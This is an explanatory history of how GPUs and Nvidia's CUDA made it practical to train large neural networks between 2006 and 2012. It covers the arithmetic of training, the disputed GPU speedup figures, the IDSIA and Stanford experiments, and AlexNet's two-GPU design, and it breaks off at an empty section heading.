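# GPUs, CUDA and the Hardware Behind the Deep Learning Breakthrough, 2006 to 2012

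## How graphics chips became programmable computers

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that calculates the colour of every pixel on a computer's screen, many times a second. It has many simple cores that do the same operation on many numbers at once, whereas a computer's general-purpose processor, the CPU, has a few fast cores suited to varied, step-by-step work. The video game market funded most of the GPU's development. In November 2006 the American chip company Nvidia announced CUDA, a system that lets programmers write general programs for its GPUs in an extended form of the language C. Over the next six years a few research groups used GPUs to train neural networks far larger than had been practical on CPUs, and in 2012 one of those networks, AlexNet, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. People have since drawn from this episode the ideas that compute, meaning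 the amount of calculation used or the hardware that supplies it, drives progress in AI, and that governments can steer AI by controlling compute.

### The arithmetic of training

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an answer. It is arranged in layers, each of which multiplies a list of numbers x by a table, or matrix, of weights W and applies a simple function f to every result, so its output is f(Wx). If the input is a 28-by-28-pixel picture of a handwritten digit, the first layer's x holds 784 numbers. If that layer has 1,000 units, its W holds 784,000 weights.

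Training repeats three steps, often millions of times:

1. **Forward pass.** The program runs an example through the layers and compares the answer with the correct label.
2. **Backpropagation.** Starting from the error at the output, the program works out for each layer a list d, which records how the error would change if each unit's sum changed a little. Multiplying d by W with its rows and columns swapped carries the signal down to the layer below. Multiplying every entry of d by every entry of x gives the effect of every single weight.
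3. **Weight update.** The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error: W becomes W − r·d·xᵀ, where r is a small number called the learning rate.

Each of these products takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight. In the first layer of the example, the forward pass alone takes 784,000 multiply-adds but only 1,000 applications of f, so nearly all of the work is multiplying matrices by vectors. If the program handles a batch of examples together, the lists x become the columns of a matrix, and the program multiplies one matrix by another. None of the 1,000 sums in a layer depends on any other, so a thousand cores could compute them at the same time.

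A single CPU core does such sums a few at a time, and by the mid-2000s single cores had stopped getting much faster. For decades, smaller transistors had switched faster and run at lower voltages, so designers could raise the clock speed without making the chip much hotter. That ended around 2004 because very small transistors leak current, which kept voltages from falling further. A faster clock now produced more heat than a desktop computer could remove, and clock speeds stalled at roughly 3 GHz, or three billion cycles a second. Cores still improved by doing more in each cycle, but manufacturers used much of their growing supply of transistors to add cores. *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (Nickolls, Buck and colleagues, 2008) described mainstream chips as "now parallel systems", and software had to change to suit them.

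### Two ways to spend transistors

Fetching a number from memory takes a processor far longer than multiplying it. CPU designers deal with the delay by giving much of the chip to caches, which keep recently used data nearby, and to control circuits that keep a single stream of varied instructions moving. Glaskowsky (2009), in a white paper hosted by Nvidia and therefore not a neutral source, cited Intel's Core i7, a CPU with 731 million transistors, four cores and 8 megabytes in its largest cache. Its arithmetic circuits filled only a small part of the chip. According to The Tech Report, the G80, the GPU that Nvidia launched with CUDA, had 128 cores and an estimated 681 million transistors, nearly as many as the Core i7.

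The G80 could do without large caches because it worked on other tasks while it waited for memory. Hwu, Kirk and colleagues estimated in *Performance Insights on Executing Non-Graphics Applications on CUDA*, a talk at the 2007 Hot Chips conference, that a read from the card's main memory took at least 200 clock cycles. The chip held thousands of small tasks ready and switched to another whenever one stalled. This required a problem that could be split into thousands of similar tasks. Nvidia's *CUDA Programming Guide* (2007) said that a GPU is well suited to problems where the same program runs on many pieces of data and does a lot of arithmetic for each memory access. Drawing a picture meets both conditions, and so does training a neural network if the programmer arranges the work well.

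### A neural network disguised as a picture

Early graphics chips could perform only the functions built into their circuits. Alex Herrera, an analyst at Jon Peddie Research, dated the move to programmable chips to 2001 in *GPU Computing Uncovered* (Computer Graphics World, 2007). That year, Nvidia's GeForce3 let game developers supply short programs, called shaders, for the chip to run on each corner of a triangle or each pixel. Ian Buck, who was at Stanford University at the time, later told The Next Platform that these programs had perhaps four or eight instructions but ran on a million pixels sixty times a second. He said his group saw that this computing capacity could be used for matrix multiplication.

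*Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, 2005) explains why the researchers turned to graphics cards. Steinkraus and Simard worked at Microsoft Research, where training a handwriting recogniser for one language could take more than three weeks. They distrusted special chips for machine learning, which in their experience were expensive, badly documented and obsolete within a few years. A high-end graphics card cost $200 to $500, and faster ones were expected soon. Neural networks suited the GPU as long as the weights stayed on the card, but the researchers rejected several other learning methods that needed too many memory accesses.

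Programmers described every calculation as a drawing. To compute a matrix, the program told the GPU to draw a triangle and keep only the part inside a rectangle. Each pixel of that rectangle held four numbers of the result, in the slots meant for colour values. The program supplied the input matrices as textures, the surface patterns that games wrap around objects. Adding two matrices was easy this way, but a weighted sum was harder because the shader for one pixel could not read the results of neighbouring pixels, and a sum needs all of them. So the program multiplied the numbers in pairs in one drawing, then added up entries over several more, each producing a smaller picture. A single training step used about twenty different shaders.

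Steinkraus and colleagues trained a two-layer network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They compared their GPU programs with a basic program and Intel's tuned mathematics library, both running on a 3 GHz Pentium 4.

| Units in the hidden layer | Basic CPU program, images per second | Intel's tuned library | Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra | ATI Radeon X800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 2.1× | 1.3× | 2.1× (unusable) |
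| 600 | 165 | 2.2× | 2.3× | 5.9× (unusable) |
| 1,000 | 89 | 2.2× | 3.3× | 7.0× (unusable) |

The best usable result was a 3.3-fold speedup, which somewhat overstates the GPU's advantage. Against the tuned library the speedup was 1.5-fold, and on the smallest network the CPU was faster. ATI's card was much faster, but it stored numbers in 24 bits, of which 16 held the digits. At that precision, a weight near 1 cannot change by less than about one part in 65,000. Training makes many tiny changes to the weights, so much of the learning was lost to rounding, and the finished network made about twice as many errors as one trained on the CPU. The 24-bit format was precise enough for running a network that had already been trained.

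Steinkraus and colleagues thought their results fell well short of the speeds the card makers advertised. They could only guess how the GPU's cache worked, because neither Nvidia nor ATI had published the details.

### From Brook to CUDA

Buck had by then moved to Nvidia. At Stanford he had helped to write Brook, a language close to C whose compiler turned programs into shaders. Scientists using Brook no longer had to express their calculations as drawing triangles, but the hardware still limited what their programs could do. A shader could read from anywhere in the card's memory but write only to its own pixel, and shaders running in parallel could not exchange results. Nvidia could address these limits by changing the chip. Beyond3D's *A Brief History of CUDA*, from June 2007, names Buck as CUDA's lead architect.

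Work on the new chip had begun before he arrived. According to Nvidia's *GeForce 8800 GPU Architecture Overview* (2006), engineers started in the summer of 2002, and their top priority was better game graphics, though they also wanted strong general arithmetic. Previous GPUs had separate units for the corners of triangles and for pixels, and one kind often sat idle while the other had too much to do. The G80 replaced both with identical cores that could do either job. This solved the graphics problem and also gave Nvidia a chip with 128 fairly general processors. The engineers added two features specifically for computing, both listed in Nvidia's *G8x Hardware Architecture* (2006): the ability to write anywhere in memory, and a small, fast memory through which cores could share data.

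Nvidia announced the G80 and CUDA on 8 November 2006. The first card, the GeForce 8800 GTX, went on sale immediately for $599, but most programmers had to wait for the tools. Nvidia released a public beta of the compiler and development kit on 16 February 2007 (Nvidia, 2007), and version 1.0 followed in June, according to the company's release notes. The compiler and the kit were free.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. Each core of the 8800 GTX could finish a multiplication and an addition in every cycle, at 1.35 billion cycles a second. With 128 cores, the card's peak was 128 × 2 × 1.35 billion, or about 346 billion FLOP/s. Nvidia quoted 518 billion for a nearly identical card sold to professionals. That figure counts a second multiplication per cycle, but Beyond3D could not establish when a program would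 get the extra multiplication.

### How a CUDA program runs

A CUDA program starts on the CPU, which sets aside space in the graphics card's global memory (768 megabytes on the 8800 GTX), copies the data there and launches a kernel. A kernel is a function that the GPU runs in many copies at once. Each copy, called a thread, works on one piece of the data. The programmer writes the kernel as ordinary C for a single thread, then specifies at launch how many threads to run and how to group them into blocks of at most 512.

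Each thread can read its block's number and its own number within that block. It uses the two numbers to calculate which piece of data to process.

The G80's cores are grouped into 16 multiprocessors of eight cores each, and the hardware assigns each block to one multiprocessor. There the block's threads can use 16 kilobytes of shared memory, which is much faster to access than global memory. They can also wait for one another at a barrier, a point in the kernel that no thread may pass until all have reached it. Shared memory and barriers let the threads in a block exchange results, which the shaders of 2005 could not do.

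The multiprocessor runs threads in groups of 32, called warps. All 32 threads carry out the same instruction on different data, which occupies the eight cores for four cycles. If the kernel contains a branch and threads in the same warp take different paths, the multiprocessor runs one path with some threads switched off, then the other path with the rest switched off. A programmer can ignore warps and still get correct results, but the program will run more slowly. Matrix multiplication is hardly affected, since every thread follows the same path throughout.

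Threads in different blocks cannot wait for one another, and the programmer may not assume that blocks run in any particular order. Adding up results from many blocks therefore usually takes a second kernel, but the hardware is free to run blocks one after another, all at once, or anything in between. The low-end GeForce 8500 GT had two multiprocessors and the 8800 GTX had sixteen, and a kernel with 1,000 blocks could run on either without changes. Nvidia advised using at least 100 blocks so that a program would speed up on future chips, and expected 1,000 to be enough for several generations. Researchers who wrote CUDA code in 2008 could therefore expect it to run faster on later cards, which was never true of code for the special chips that Steinkraus and colleagues complained about.

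### Why matrices suit the chip and simple sums do not

Nickolls and colleagues introduce CUDA with a small task. Given two lists x and y and a number a, the program replaces each y with ax + y. If the lists have a million entries, with one thread per entry and 256 threads per block, the program needs 3,907 blocks (1,000,000 / 256, rounded up). That makes 1,000,192 threads. The last 192 have numbers beyond the end of the list, so they do nothing.

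Each entry takes two FLOP, a multiplication and an addition. It also needs two reads from global memory (x and y) and one write (the new y), at four bytes each, for a total of 12 bytes. The 8800 GTX's memory can move 86.4 billion bytes a second, enough for 7.2 billion entries, or 14.4 billion FLOP/s. The cores can do 346 billion FLOP/s, so even the best code runs at about 4% of the chip's peak, because the cores spend the rest of the time waiting for data.

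The million results take at least 0.14 milliseconds to compute, but copying the two lists from the CPU's memory to the card takes 2 milliseconds, even at the 4 billion bytes a second that Nvidia gave as the best case. For this reason, Steinkraus and colleagues had already advised loading the weights onto the card once and leaving them there.

Even a task limited by memory speed could run faster on a GPU, because graphics memory was much faster than a CPU's. Hwu and colleagues measured this same routine at 19.4 times the speed of a 2.2 GHz Opteron CPU, and a whole application built on it at 11.8 times. Some of their other figures overstate the GPU's advantage. The most striking, a 416-fold gain in reconstructing medical scans, compared a GPU running at 96 billion FLOP/s with a CPU program that managed 0.23 billion, far below what that processor could do. Kirk's employment at Nvidia is another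 reason for caution. The talk did include a warning that a speed-up also depends on how well the CPU suits the task, and that getting a large one typically meant trying about twenty versions of a program.

To keep all its cores busy, the 8800 GTX has to do 4 FLOP for every byte it moves (346 divided by 86.4). Computing ax + y takes one sixth of a FLOP per byte. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows each takes 2n³ FLOP, and the two inputs and the result together fill 12n² bytes, so the ratio is n/6 FLOP per byte. At n = 1,000 that is 167, about forty times what is needed to keep the cores busy, because each number in the input matrices is used in a thousand different sums.

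But the data has to be reused on the chip. If each thread fetches a row of the first matrix and a column of the second from global memory, it moves 8 bytes for every 2 FLOP, which is hardly better than before. In *Optimization Principles and Application Performance Evaluation of a Multithreaded GPU Using CUDA*, Ryoo, Rodrigues and colleagues (2008) got 10.58 billion FLOP/s from such a program on matrices of about 4,000 rows, roughly 3% of peak.

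The remedy is to cut the matrices into square tiles, and Nvidia's guide works through it with tiles of 16 by 16. A block of 256 threads computes one tile of the result:

1. Each thread copies one number from a tile of the first matrix and one from a tile of the second into shared memory.
2. The threads wait at a barrier until both tiles are complete.
3. Each thread does 16 multiply-adds, reading only from shared memory.
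4. The threads wait again, then move on to the next pair of tiles, adding to their running totals until they reach the end of the row.

In each round the block moves 512 numbers, or 2,048 bytes, and does 8,192 FLOP. That is 4 FLOP per byte, just enough for the chip to reach its peak speed. Real programs fell short of that peak for other reasons, but memory no longer limited them to a few per cent of it.

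Batches matter in training because of the same arithmetic. A program that takes one example at a time reads each four-byte weight and does one multiply-add with it in the forward pass, which is half a FLOP per byte. If it takes a hundred examples together, it can use the weight a hundred times for each read. Steinkraus and colleagues sent images to the card in groups of 1,000 but updated the weights after every image, because that worked better for handwriting. These frequent updates, along with the awkwardness of the shaders, probably kept them from getting the card's full speed.

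### Who paid for it

Nvidia could recover the cost of designing its chips from gamers, while a company that designed a chip for a few thousand scientists had to recover the whole cost from them. Herrera observed that even Nvidia's profitable line for professional designers used mostly the same silicon as its gaming cards. CUDA also ran on gaming hardware, and worked on every card in the GeForce 8 family. TechPowerUp, another hardware site, listed launch prices in that family from $89 to $599. The professional version of the top chip, the Tesla C870, cost $1,299 and had twice the memory but no display output. A research group that didn't need the extra memory and support could buy nearly the same computing power in a shop for less than half the price. TechSpot (2007) quoted John Nickolls, Nvidia's director of architecture for GPU computing, as saying that the GPU people already owned was "just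 sitting there in your PC most of the time".

This was still a gamble, because every chip included the circuits for general computing even though the great majority of buyers only played games. The Tech Report called the G80 the largest chip its reviewer had seen and expected it to be very expensive to make, because larger chips are more likely to contain defects. Herrera wrote, without giving dollar figures, that Nvidia had added "cost, schedule, and risk" to its main product, and that the company's next step, more precise arithmetic, had virtually no use in graphics.

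Herrera suspected that one motive was fear that graphics chips could disappear, as separate chips for sound and networking had when larger chips absorbed their functions. A GPU that did more than graphics would be harder to absorb. CUDA does not seem to have been investors' main concern in 2007, since the jump in Nvidia's share price that Herrera mentions came from a rumour that Intel would buy the company. Nvidia reported a record year when it invited financial analysts to a meeting that June.

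Nvidia's rival ATI had announced what it called Stream Computing earlier, on 29 September 2006, with test results showing 16-fold and 20-fold gains in financial and seismic calculations. But Newton (2007), in the newsletter *Engineering Automation Report*, described this as a change of direction without a specific product, whereas Nvidia provided a C compiler. The CPU maker AMD bought ATI in 2006 for $5.4 billion and said it would put CPU and GPU cores on a single chip from 2008, a plan it called Fusion.

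Gruener reported in *Nvidia's CUDA is Already 5 Years Old* that Nvidia claimed to have sold more than 350 million GPUs that could run CUDA by late 2011. Programmers had downloaded the toolkit about a million times. Even if each download was by a different person, that is only one person for every 350 chips, so most of the buyers who helped pay for the hardware had not downloaded the toolkit.

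## Training neural networks on graphics cards, 2009 to 2012

With CUDA, researchers no longer had to express a neural network's computations as graphics operations. In 2009, they usually trained networks with many layers in two stages. The first, unsupervised pretraining, trained the layers one at a time on unlabelled data. The second used backpropagation to adjust the whole network on labelled examples. A group at Stanford University used a GPU to speed up the pretraining, while a group in Switzerland used the same model of graphics card to train networks without pretraining.

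### Pretraining at Stanford

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) aimed to train deep belief networks and sparse coding models with about 100 million weights. The largest of the four published networks they listed for comparison had 3.8 million. They attributed the smaller sizes partly to training times, which ran to weeks on a CPU.

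A deep belief network is a stack of layers that learn one after another. Each layer connects visible units x, which hold the data, to hidden units h. Hidden unit j switches on with probability σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ), where bⱼ is an adjustable offset and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training repeats three steps:

1. The program sets the visible units to an example and switches the hidden units on or off at random, with the probabilities just given.
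2. It runs the weights backwards to reconstruct the example from the hidden units, then computes the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
3. It changes each weight wᵢⱼ in proportion to the average of xᵢhⱼ on the real data minus the average of xᵢhⱼ on the reconstructions.

The hidden units of a finished layer then serve as the data for the next one. None of this needs labels.

Sparse coding learns a set of building blocks bⱼ, such as pen strokes, and reconstructs each input x by adding together a few of them in amounts aⱼ. It chooses the blocks and amounts that minimise ½‖x − Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ‖² + β Σⱼ|aⱼ|, summed over the inputs. The first term penalises bad reconstructions and the second pushes most of the amounts to zero.

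Both methods are hard to spread over a cluster of computers because each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one. A GPU can divide the work within a single update. Raina and colleagues kept all the parameters in the card's global memory for the whole run and copied in unlabelled examples in chunks as large as would fit. The program then took a few examples at a time (192 for the deep belief networks) and computed the update without accessing the CPU's memory. It used a library of GPU routines for the matrix products. For the remaining steps, each block of threads handled one example, and each thread handled one unit of that example. Neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses, so the hardware can combine their reads into a single memory access.

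They ran this on a GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 cores, and compared it with a dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU. The times below are for training one layer on a million examples.

| Visible × hidden units | Weights | Dual-core CPU | GTX 280 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 million | 497 s | 38.6 s | 12.9× |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2× |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 36.9 million | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0× |
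| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45.1 million | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6× |

Raina and colleagues wanted to train the largest model on tens of millions of examples. Training on ten million would take about 4.8 hours on the GPU and 14.5 days on the CPU.

For bigger images they connected each overlapping patch of 24 by 24 pixels to its own group of hidden units. This replaced a few large matrices with many small ones, and the speedup fell to about tenfold. Their biggest network, with four layers and 96 million weights, used this design, so their main result, cutting the training of such a network from several weeks to about a day, relied on the tenfold speedup rather than the seventyfold one.

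Sparse coding ran 5 to 15 times faster on the GPU. This comparison is less direct, because the CPU ran an existing Matlab program that used a different algorithm. Raina and colleagues had devised a new algorithm for the GPU. Each thread calculates the best value of one aⱼ, treating the others as fixed, and the program then moves every aⱼ part of the way towards its calculated value.

### How much of the speedup came from the chip

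The third model in the table had 8.8 times as many weights as the second. The GPU took 7.5 times as long on it, roughly in proportion, but the dual-core CPU took 31 times as long. Raina and colleagues attributed the high speedups on large models to the GPU handling large matrices more efficiently. Their timings suggest that the CPU's falling efficiency mattered much more.

By a rough count, one training step takes about 10 FLOP per weight, because it goes through the weights five times (three times to compute units and twice for the update), with a multiplication and an addition each time. On that basis, the GPU ran at about 230 billion FLOP/s on the second model and 260 billion on the largest, while the CPU dropped from 14 billion to under 4 billion. If the CPU had kept up its earlier pace, the GPU would have been about 19 times faster on the largest model, not 73 times. The CPU program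 already used both cores and the faster of two tuned mathematics libraries, and Raina and colleagues did not explain why it slowed down.

Many papers of the time reported gains like this, and a team at Intel challenged them in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010). The team ran 14 tasks on a GTX 280 and on Intel's four-core Core i7-960, using code tuned for each chip. On average the GPU was 2.5 times faster. It was slower on two tasks, one of them sorting, and its largest gain was 14.9-fold, in detecting collisions between objects. For a simulation of fluid flow, where earlier work had reported a 114-fold speedup, the team measured a 5-fold speedup. On matrix multiplication, the task closest to neural network training, the GPU reached 364 billion FLOP/s and the CPU 94 billion, a ratio of 3.9.

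Intel sells CPUs, so it had an interest in the result. The test also compared a graphics card from June 2008 with a CPU from October 2009, as bit-tech's *GPUs 'only' 14 times faster than CPUs* (2010) noted. On the other hand, Lee and colleagues left out the time for copying data to the card, which favoured the GPU. This hardly matters for training, because the weights stay on the card.

Andy Keane, who ran Nvidia's GPU computing business, answered on the company's blog. CDRinfo's *Intel Claims GPUs Are Only Up To 14 Times Faster Than CPUs* quotes him at length. He was amused that a competitor had announced that Nvidia's chip was "*only* up to 14 times faster", and said that hundreds of developers had seen gains of 100 times or more. He also objected that Intel had used an old card and run unoptimised code on it. The complaint about unoptimised code is hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues'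 account, since they report that they tuned most of the tasks for both chips and used the best available code for the others.

Keane's better argument was that GPUs took less effort to program well. He wrote that getting full speed from a multi-core CPU required experts like Intel's, whereas students at MIT had got over 35 times more performance from a GPU for the same hours of programming. Joel Hruska, in HotHardware's *Intel, NVIDIA Slug It Out Over CPU vs GPU Performance*, agreed that ordinary programmers might not be able to repeat Intel's tuning. But he pointed out that Intel had never claimed parallel programming was easy on a CPU, and that it is hard on both kinds of chip.

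The two companies measured different things. Intel compared chips running code that experts had tuned, while a research group cares about what it can get running in a few weeks. If a four-core CPU had come within a factor of 3.9 of the GPU, ten million examples would have taken it about 19 hours instead of 14.5 days. The GPU was still clearly the better buy for this work, but the seventyfold speedup depended as much on the CPU program as on the card.

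### Plain backpropagation in Switzerland

Researchers had good reason to think that deep networks needed pretraining. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal at each layer by weights and slopes that are often small, so the signal can shrink exponentially before it reaches the lowest layers, which then hardly learn. Pretraining gives those layers useful weights before backpropagation starts.

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, including Jürgen Schmidhuber, asked whether deep networks might simply need more training time. At IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano, they trained plain networks on MNIST without pretraining, starting from small random weights and updating them after every image. A GTX 280 ran the forward pass and backpropagation about 40 times faster than their CPU.

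| Hidden layers | Weights | Training time | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 million | 23.4 hours | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 million | 44.2 hours | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 million | 66.7 hours | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 million | 114.5 hours | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 million | 107.7 hours | 0.44% |

On a CPU, at a fortieth of the speed, the best network would have needed about six months of training. The card's memory speed probably mattered more than its arithmetic speed. Each update moves 16 bytes, because the program reads the weight once in the forward pass, once in the backward pass and once more before writing the new value. Cireşan and colleagues reported up to 5 billion weight updates a second. That rate moves about 80 billion bytes a second, more than half of what the card's memory can deliver, while the arithmetic took only about 5% of the cores' capacity. Intel's team put the GTX 280's memory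 at 4.7 times the speed of the Core i7's, so the 40-fold gain probably also reflects some inefficiency in the CPU program.

Networks this large could easily have memorised the 60,000 training images. To prevent this, the program deformed every digit in a new way at the start of each pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. It stretched and sheared the digits, rotated them by up to 15 degrees (half that for 1s and 7s, which look alike), and added distortions that imitate small hand tremors. Deforming the whole set took 93 seconds on the CPU, so the group moved the slowest part of the process to the GPU as well.

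An error of 0.35% is 35 wrong digits out of 10,000. The previous record, 0.39%, was set by a convolutional network with pretraining. Cireşan and colleagues called their result significantly better, but a difference of four digits could easily be due to chance. More importantly, backpropagation alone could train a plain network with five hidden layers to perform as well as the best pretrained system. Many researchers had doubted this was possible. The training required a lot of computing and a nearly endless supply of labelled images.

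They concluded more broadly that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", though they added that the future belonged to methods combining both. Their later experiments allow a rough check. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) trained small networks with a single hidden layer of 800 units. These had an error rate of about 1.8% without deformed images and about 0.7% with them. Moving to the large, deep network halved that to 0.35%. The deformations, a technique that other researchers had published in 2003, therefore cut the error by a slightly larger factor than the extra size did. Averaging the answers of seven small networks, each trained on digits squeezed to a different width, brought the error to 0.43%, and seven large ones reached 0.31%. On this problem, the evidence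 that hardware mattered more than algorithms is weak, although the GPU made all of these methods much easier to try.

### Convolutional networks

The group's next programs used convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, for example one with 5 by 5 weights, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. These sums form a new image called a map. Because the layer uses the same weights at every position, it has far fewer weights to learn than a fully connected layer, but it still does a great deal of arithmetic.

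Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard had already run convolutional networks on graphics cards for document processing in 2006, before CUDA existed. The IDSIA group later described their speedups as modest. Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, used CUDA and reported speedups of 95 to 115 times over a CPU program that ran on only one core.

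In *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues wrote that earlier GPU programs were either built around the limits of the hardware or relied on general-purpose libraries. Their program let the user choose the number of layers, the number of maps and the size of the filters. The network, later known as DanNet after Dan Cireşan, used max-pooling, which shrinks each map by keeping only the largest value in every small square.

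In the forward pass, each thread computed one unit of a map. Backpropagation was harder to divide among threads because each unit passes its error to many units in the layer below. If every thread pushed its error downwards, several threads could update the same number at once. Cireşan and colleagues instead assigned each thread to a unit in the lower layer, where it collected the errors from above. This avoided conflicting updates but required more complicated code to work out which units to collect from. Nvidia's newer cards also had a general cache, so the group could skip much of the hand-tuning that shared memory had required. Moving the program from a GTX 285 to a GTX 480 made it two to three times faster.

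The GPU was 10 times faster on small networks and more than 60 times faster on huge ones than a CPU program that only the compiler had optimised. Intel's objection applies to these figures too. The largest gain came on NORB, a collection of stereo photographs of toys, where one pass through the images took 35 minutes instead of over 35 hours. Training took about five passes, so a network was ready in three hours instead of a week.

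That speed let the group train its best NORB design 100 times from different random weights, which would have taken about two years on the CPU. The average error was 2.53%, against a previous record of 2.87%, but single runs ranged from 1.72% to 3.69%, so one run alone could have landed on either side of the record. The same network had averaged 7.86% before the group began shifting the training images slightly and adding a fixed filter that brings out contrast, so much of the improvement again came from changes other than size. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, going from 100 to 300 maps per layer cut the error only from 20.26% to 19.51%, and going to 400 did not help.

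In February 2012, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber averaged the outputs of larger numbers of convolutional networks in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*. Thirty-five networks reached an error rate of 0.23% on MNIST, close to the human rate of 0.2% or so. Each took almost 14 hours to train, or about 20 days of GPU time in all. On CIFAR-10, eight networks reached 11.21%. The group also trained on nearly a million handwritten Chinese characters, where one pass through the data took 3.4 hours. They estimated that training on a CPU would have taken more than a year. Their error rate on one version of this task was 6.5%, compared with 10.01% for the best earlier method.

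The IDSIA team's twenty-five networks, trained for 37 hours on four GPUs, misread 0.54% of the German traffic signs in the test. The organisers of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark published a matching score for the team after the contest's final in August 2011, with 99.46% correct, ahead of another team's convolutional network at 98.31%. Human volunteers averaged 98.84%, so they made about twice as many errors. To get the human figure, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, divided the test images among 32 people and showed each image once. Individual scores varied. The final was a fairer test than the online round in January, in which some teams sent in so many entries to tune their programs to the test images that the organisers capped submissions at ten. IDSIA had led that round by a hundredth of a percentage point.

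IDSIA also says it won a 2011 contest in reading Chinese handwriting and two 2012 contests in analysing medical and biological images. One of the 2012 contests involved tracing the boundaries of neurons in microscope pictures. Four members of the group co-wrote the organisers' account of it, *Crowdsourcing the creation of image segmentation algorithms for connectomics* (Arganda-Carreras, Turaga and colleagues, 2015). The other involved finding dividing cells in breast cancer tissue. *Deep Learning for Semantic Segmentation vs. Classification in Computational Pathology* reports that the group's method had an F-score of 0.782 in that contest, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

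### The method that lasted

Raina and colleagues measured how fast their networks trained but not whether the larger ones recognised anything better. They argued only that scaling up might bring large benefits. The Swiss group also measured accuracy, and its results favoured backpropagation on labelled images over the unsupervised pretraining that the Stanford group had accelerated. Within a few years, image recognition researchers had largely dropped pretraining, and backpropagation on labelled images was standard. Much of the Stanford engineering, such as keeping the weights on the card, suited either method.

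Pretraining was more successful in speech recognition for a time. At the University of Toronto, Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton used GPUs to pretrain deep belief networks that identified the sounds of speech. Learning from unlabelled data returned years later in language models, though these also learn by backpropagation, with the next word in a text as the label.

In their 2012 paper, Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA wrote that pretraining was unnecessary given enough labelled data but might still help with small datasets. Their own tests had plenty of labels, or used deformed images to make up for a shortage. In the 2012 experiments they also shrank every image to 48 by 48 pixels or less, so they had not yet shown that the method would work on ordinary photographs.

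## AlexNet and the ImageNet contest of 2012

The test on ordinary photographs came from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled pictures. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived it in 2006 and wanted it to cover every noun in English, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history published by the Computer History Museum. Li and her students gathered images from the web and sorted them using WordNet, a database of words and the relations between them. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the images, and finished in 2009.

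Li started a yearly contest in 2010. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and tested them on another 150,000. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. Allowing five guesses makes sense because a photograph may show several objects but has only one official label. According to the organisers' own account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the leading earlier contest had only 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010.

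The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Both winners computed hand-designed summaries of each picture and passed them to a fairly simple classifier.

### The entry from Toronto

Ilya Sutskever, one of Geoffrey Hinton's graduate students at the University of Toronto, believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data. Hsu writes that in 2011 Sutskever persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to train a convolutional network on ImageNet. Krizhevsky had already written a CUDA program for such networks and used it on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. He extended it to run on several GPUs and trained the new network on a computer with two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. He adjusted and retrained the network for about a year.

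The network, later named AlexNet, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and takes in colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. *Hardware for Machine Learning* (Sze, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compares it with LeNet-5, a well-known digit-reading network of the 1990s. AlexNet has 61 million weights, compared with LeNet-5's 60,000, and needs 724 million multiply-adds per image, about 2,100 times LeNet-5's 341,000.

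### Fitting the network onto two cards

Each card, a GeForce GTX 580, had 3 gigabytes of memory. Sixty million weights at four bytes each fill only 240 megabytes, but training also needs memory for the recent changes to every weight. It needs still more to store the outputs of 650,000 units for each of the 128 images in a batch, which backpropagation uses later. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), report that 1.2 million images were enough to train networks too big for one card, so they put half of the filters and units on each of two cards.

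The two cards could read each other's memory directly, but transfers still took time, so the cards exchanged data only at certain layers. Filters in the third convolutional layer used the second layer's maps from both cards. Filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers used only the maps on their own card, which also halved the arithmetic in those layers. The fully connected layers took input from both cards.

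The team compared this network with one that had half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers and ran on a single card. The smaller network's top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points higher, and it took slightly longer to train.

The convolutional and fully connected layers make very different demands on a GPU. By Sze and colleagues' count, the convolutional layers hold only 2.3 million weights but do 666 million of the 724 million multiply-adds, so they use each weight about 290 times per image. Such reuse keeps a GPU's cores busy. The fully connected layers hold the other 58.6 million weights and use each one once per image. Batches of 128 images let the program use those weights 128 times for each read from memory.

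### Learning faster without memorising

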